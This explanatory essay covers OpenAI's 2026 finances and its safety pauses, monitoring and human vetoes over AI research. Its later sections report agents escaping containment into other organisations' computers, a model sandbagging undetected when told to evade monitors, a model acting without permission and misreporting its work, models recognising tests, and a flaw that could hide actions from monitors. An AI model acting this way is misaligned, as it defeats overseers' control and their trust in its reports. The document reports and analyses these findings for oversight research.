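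If OpenAI's revenue doubled every year, it would cover nearly all of the compute bill by the end of 2030, but much of it would arrive after payments were due. OpenAI expects a shortfall even with very fast growth. *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the company will spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, about 80% above its forecast, and that the gap will be $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI forecasts about $105 billion in revenue for 2027, triple the 2026 figure.

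If annualised revenue is still $50 billion in January, it would have to grow by about 12% a month to meet that forecast, reaching about $190 billion by December for the year's revenue to total $105 billion. Annualised revenue did not grow in October or November.

If revenue growth falls short, OpenAI can buy less compute instead of raising another $643 billion from investors. Friar writes that the company commits capital in stages as demand appears and keeps its contracts flexible. If revenue grows by 50% a year and investors still provide $278 billion, OpenAI could spend $491 billion on compute, or 57% of the planned amount. In practice, if revenue grows slowly, OpenAI would probably both raise more outside money and buy less compute.

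The table leaves out money that outsiders put into OpenAI's suppliers. Stan points out that partners finance much of the construction, so some of the borrowing doesn't appear in OpenAI's cash flow. A lender that lost confidence in one of those partners could slow OpenAI's growth, even if it had never dealt with OpenAI.

How much a company relies on investors depends partly on how it does business. From July to September, Anthropic had an operating loss of only $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion, and its cash flow was positive. It could come much closer than OpenAI to running the loop on customers' money alone. Even so, it raised $81 billion in its November stock-market listing, according to the Wall Street Journal.

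### Forecasts, sales and other people's decisions

AI systems can do much of the work of bringing in money, such as forecasting demand, answering customers' questions and drafting documents for investors. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar includes Finance among the teams that have made AI agents a primary way of working.

Friar also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving OpenAI's models by 20%, which lets the same budget serve 25% more usage. Lowering this cost is the most direct way for AI work to get more out of OpenAI's budget, since nobody outside the company has to agree to it. But OpenAI may not keep the whole gain. The day before her article appeared, it cut the price of one model by 80% and of another by 20%.

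Most other ways of getting money end with somebody else's decision:

| What AI systems can do | What has to follow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand and make sales offers | A purchase | Customers |
| Write documents for a funding round | An investment | Investors |
| Prepare a loan application | A loan at a bearable interest rate | Lenders |
| Compare dates and prices for a stock-market listing | Approval of the listing | OpenAI's board and, for its part, the market regulator |

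Customers and investors might also hand their decisions to AI systems. But those systems would be working for them, and a better analysis of OpenAI's finances could just as easily lead them to refuse OpenAI their money. Automating its whole finance department would not give OpenAI any control over those decisions.

Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI's March round, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). In September, Sam Altman said that the company wouldn't go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. That also delays the $35 billion, unless OpenAI reaches the milestone first or Amazon changes the terms. Borrowing the money instead wouldn't be easy, because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies.

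AI could replace some of the people in this process without changing the amount raised. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Turns to Wachtell for Latest Fundraising Round* (2026) reports that an outside law firm advised on the March deal. If AI systems had done the lawyers' work, OpenAI would have saved some fees and perhaps some weeks, but investors would still have had to decide whether to invest.

### A year on the chips it already has

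How OpenAI pays for compute doesn't matter to someone who defines AI research narrowly, because the company already has its chips. Someone who defines it broadly will argue that funding matters, because AI progress has depended on more compute every year and compute stops growing when funding stops growing.

Chips cost money even when nobody buys new ones, which is a problem for the narrow position. A company has to pay for electricity and staff, and OpenAI also has to pay the owners of the computers it uses. It is unclear whether these costs can safely be ignored for one year.

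Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion from July to September, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Adding the $10 billion of revenue gives costs of $20.9 billion for the quarter, or about $84 billion a year. Electricity is a small part of that, and renting the machines must cost far more. At an invented price of $60 per megawatt-hour, running 1.9 gigawatts all year would cost about $1 billion, and running three times as much capacity would cost $3 billion.

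OpenAI says that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, while 杨 puts its cash at more than $100 billion. With costs of $84 billion a year, $100 billion would last about 14 months without any revenue or new investment. If customers kept paying at that quarter's rate, it would last more than two years.

The narrow position therefore passes for one year, and nearly passes for the 17 months that Chan and colleagues' example takes to reach a tenfold speed-up. Without revenue, those 17 months would cost about $118 billion, which is more than the lower estimate of OpenAI's reserves but less than the higher one. With revenue, they would use up only about $62 billion of the reserves. A forecaster can leave fundraising out of such a claim, as long as it is clear that someone will keep covering the costs.

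OpenAI could lose access to the chips it rents if it fell behind on payments, while a company that owned its chips could miss other payments and still have them. OpenAI has also committed to paying for new capacity. Commitments of $750 billion, spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, would come to $150 billion a year, well above its present costs. It could keep its compute and spending at present levels only if its contracts let it turn down the new capacity.

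Over five years, the broad position is clearly right and, if anything, slightly understated. At its present rate of loss, OpenAI couldn't keep the compute it has without new money, let alone add to it. But revenue and investment respond differently to better AI. Revenue grew about tenfold in two years as the models improved, so it meets the test for an accumulable input. Investment depends on what investors expect and what else they could buy. They provided $122 billion in March but hesitated over $20 billion in the autumn, although the models had improved and revenue had roughly doubled in between. In Epoch AI's GATE model, people reinvest part of the gains from automation. That may be a reasonable assumption for a whole economy over many years, but it is a poor guide to whether one company can close a funding round.

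### Is dividing up the chips research or finance?

OpenAI also has to decide who uses the compute it has paid for. Friar calls compute "an actively managed portfolio", with the best hardware for training frontier models and cheaper machines for large volumes of customers' work. For researchers waiting for chips, this allocation determines whose ideas get tested, though a chief financial officer might naturally see it as a financial matter.

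A narrow boundary around AI research includes research management and excludes finance, so it matters which label chip allocation gets. Suppose AI systems proposed every experiment and ran those that a human finance committee had approved. If the committee's work counted as finance, the company could claim fully automated AI research while people still chose which experiments to run. The claim would mean almost nothing, since choosing ideas is the first step in any account of AI research. Dividing chips *between research projects* should therefore count as research, whichever department does it.

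Dividing chips between research and customers, by contrast, trades faster research now against more compute later, so the decision belongs with finance and inside a broad boundary. In an invented example, a company uses 40% of its chips for research and 60% for customers, and an AI system moves a third of the customers' chips to research. Research compute rises by half without the company buying any chips. But the company may lose up to a third of its revenue, leaving it less money for chips next year.

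It can still make a narrow claim about speed wrong. "The stock of chips taken as given" could mean all the company's chips or only those its researchers use. In the example, the company's total stays constant while the number its researchers use grows by 50%. Someone who measured only the total would credit better algorithms with progress that came from extra experiments. A narrow claim about speed should therefore hold research compute fixed, or state how much of it came from customers.

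## Safety reviews and release decisions at OpenAI in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI's leaders stopped several of its next training runs, although the company had the chips, money and researchers for them. They did so after incidents in which the company's AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and, in some cases, got into other organisations' computers. Each time, people decided what to stop and when to start again. Whether a company that keeps such decisions for people has fully automated its AI research depends on whether the decisions count as research.

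### The pauses and the shelved model

After the first incident, in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each piece of work before letting it resume. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

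OpenAI had another reason for caution. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported on August 7 that the company was delaying its next model, later released as GPT-6 Astra, because of what it might be able to do in a cyberattack. The top level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, is called Critical. A model that reaches it needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached that level. By then the company had set stricter security requirements and had restarted the large run on August 28.

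A wider pause began on September 20, and a week later OpenAI gave up its plan to release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October.

| What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks, at first on a smaller scale |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Restarted on August 28 |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Training and internal use resumed on October 1 |
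| The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November |

OpenAI said its September pause in frontier model training lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public did not learn that training had resumed until October 23, three weeks after the fact, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any safety incident.

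"Safety review", as used loosely for what happened around these stops, covers running evaluations, judging whether the results are good enough, and holding the authority to train, use or release a model. AI systems have taken over much more of the running of evaluations than of the judgment or the authority.

### Running the evaluations

Testing a model is part of AI R&D under Chan and colleagues' definition, which includes safety research. Much of this testing is also easy to automate. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by simulating more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

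AI systems also monitor models during training. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use to generate text. With a fixed number of chips, those models would generate about 17% less text than they could without monitoring.

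During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. Training resumed after OpenAI fixed these problems. AI work on safety therefore probably shortened a delay in AI research, although the agents' search had limits. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research also found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

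People still have to notice when a test is no longer reliable. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts lead tests against a hardened browser and operating system, which revealed attacks that no benchmark covered.

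Designing better tests and safeguards is itself research, and Anthropic has tried using AI for some of it, for example in its project on weak supervisors. Its August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers covered ten target failures and compared the systems with 28 human researchers on seven of them. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, so the study doesn't show whether such systems could replace human researchers.

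Additional testing is less useful if the model knows it is being tested. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being caught. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. He expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. Even a laboratory that automated every test could still need somebody to decide how much to trust the scores.

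### Judging whether the results suffice

GPT-6.1 Astra gave up on hard tasks less readily than earlier models, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called safety a matter of trade-offs and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

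A company can't determine by testing how much unauthorised work to accept in return for persistence. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, even though it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This seems similar to one of the faults that had kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1. The fault may have been milder in the new model, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Either way, someone had to weigh this regression against the model's other results.

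Software can apply a safety judgment once people have turned it into a number. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff may use them. It has also proposed that training would have to stop if how often a model recognises that it is being tested exceeds a set limit. A program could enforce a limit of 5%, for example, but people would first have to choose 5% rather than 2% or 10%.

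On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more demanding procedure. A company would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls this standard an "aspirational north star" and doubts that its documentation can soon be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or public deployment.

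An AI system could probably draft most of a safety case, since a safety case consists of claims and the evidence for them. If the same system had also run the tests, the people reading the case would depend on that system for nearly all their information about it. Outside evaluators could give them a second opinion.

In September, after Anthropic had promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Goodfire will analyse models during training, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Apollo Research will investigate whether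 models could secretly work against their developers.

Apollo's assignment shows how much of this work is judgment. Over four months, a team of six will assess four claims, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training didn't reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
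- The monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Automated tests can supply evidence for all four, but the third is a claim about something that hasn't happened, and a clean record is only as reliable as the monitoring that produced it.

The evaluators have less access than employees do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The terms reported let outsiders form and publish a judgment, but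 none lets them stop a training run.

### The authority to stop and to go on

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the September guidelines would also require several senior managers to review the safety case before a training run, and any of them could refuse. The successive reviewers would include the head of the research area or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews, which suggests that the guidelines assume these managers are people.

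OpenAI has begun to automate one part of this authority, the power to stop. When it released GPT-6 Astra, it let its monitors halt suspicious activity automatically. People had a larger role during training. Under the August rules, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Relying on people to respond to alerts may be too slow. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in September the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. It isn't clear whether the alert belonged to the most serious class. A week later, OpenAI proposed pausing runs automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This would help when the people on call are asleep, but not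 when somebody acknowledges the alert and then takes two hours to act.

Letting software stop a run is very different from letting it continue one. A monitor that stops runs too often wastes computing power and annoys researchers, but an AI system that could overrule a human refusal would hold the authority itself. OpenAI does not propose this in any of its 2026 documents.

### Internal use and public release

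A laboratory can learn from a model it doesn't sell, and can use that model to write code for the next one. Anthropic's staff, for example, already use an internal model in their work. To run a research loop, a laboratory therefore needs permission to train models and use them internally, but not to release them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different safeguards. Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for releasing a model to users. A model can therefore fall short of that bar and still be good enough for OpenAI's own researchers. It isn't clear whether the researchers kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. If they did, shelving the release kept it from customers but may not have slowed the research.

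The September pause also covered evaluation and internal use with tools, so while it lasted, OpenAI's most capable models couldn't do the kind of work that a feedback loop depends on.

A small calculation shows how much the position of the veto matters. Suppose that a laboratory needs 90 days to develop a model and ten more to review it before its own researchers may use it. (All the numbers are invented.) AI then makes development ten times as fast:

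| When people review the model | Days per model | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Before internal use, with the review as slow as ever | 9 + 10 = 19 | 5.3 times |
| Before internal use, with AI doing eight days' worth of tests in 0.8 days | 9 + 0.8 + 2 = 11.8 | 8.5 times |
| Only before public release | 9, down from 90 | 10 times |

In the last row, the researchers start using each model as soon as it is finished, while others are still deciding whether to sell it. In the first two rows, the researchers have to wait for reviewers, and if the reviewers refuse, the loop stops until they approve.

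A model that is never released to the public can still affect its successors. The September guidelines recommend keeping track of every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models' answers, so that the company can undo the effects. A veto on public release does not prevent these uses. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applied its risk process to released models and only in some cases to models used internally. The alignment test that OpenAI introduced with Astra, which a model must pass before staff can use it, is therefore a more important check on a research loop than the decision to shelve GPT-6.1.

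The distinction is less sharp over several years. OpenAI pays for chips partly with revenue from customers, who can't pay for a model that stays inside the company. A veto on release can therefore slow a broad loop even if it never affects a narrow one.

### Does a veto count as research?

One reason to count safety decisions as part of AI research and development is that they are hard to separate from the research itself. Suppose a model in training learns to cheat on its tasks. Stopping the run is both a safety decision, because the model may cheat elsewhere, and an ordinary research decision, because the training isn't teaching what it should. The chief scientist might well give both reasons. Apollo's definition of a complete handoff avoids this difficulty by ruling out any human authorization.

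On that view, full automation includes handing over the authority, so a company that keeps a human veto has to say that its research is not fully automated. A claim of full automation would then serve as a warning that humans had given up the veto. But this definition would also make the veto look like the next task to automate after coding and running experiments, and a research department told to automate everything would have a reason to remove it.

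The opposing view is that a veto is a right rather than a task AI has yet to master. People can keep the right to refuse a training run even when AI systems would judge the run better than people would, just as a Texas city council keeps its vote on a tax abatement whatever software can do. On this view, a company could claim full automation while its leaders approved every run. The view works well for claims about capability, since the approvals aren't evidence of what the AI systems can do.

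The claim that "people keep a veto" is easy to misuse. A company could truthfully make it if its chief scientist spends a week on a safety case and sometimes refuses approval, but also if a manager approves fifty runs a day from summaries the AI has written.

It is better to count only part of a safety review as AI R&D. Running the tests and interpreting the results belong inside, because they are research by any ordinary standard. The authority to accept or refuse the remaining risk belongs outside, provided that anyone claiming full automation states which vetoes people keep and how they use them. A claim about speed has to account for any veto on training or internal use, wherever the boundary lies.

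In 2026 these vetoes depended mostly on the companies' own rules, which the companies could change. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew the commitment in February. OpenAI says its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. The disadvantage would grow with automation. If a laboratory moved ten times as fast as it does today, it would lose as much progress in an 11-day pause as it now makes in 110 days.

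InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits for all developers on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Before a model crossed each limit, its developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. They say that society should decide how far AI may go. Part of the authority would then lie outside any company's control, so a company could not hand that part to its AI systems. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.
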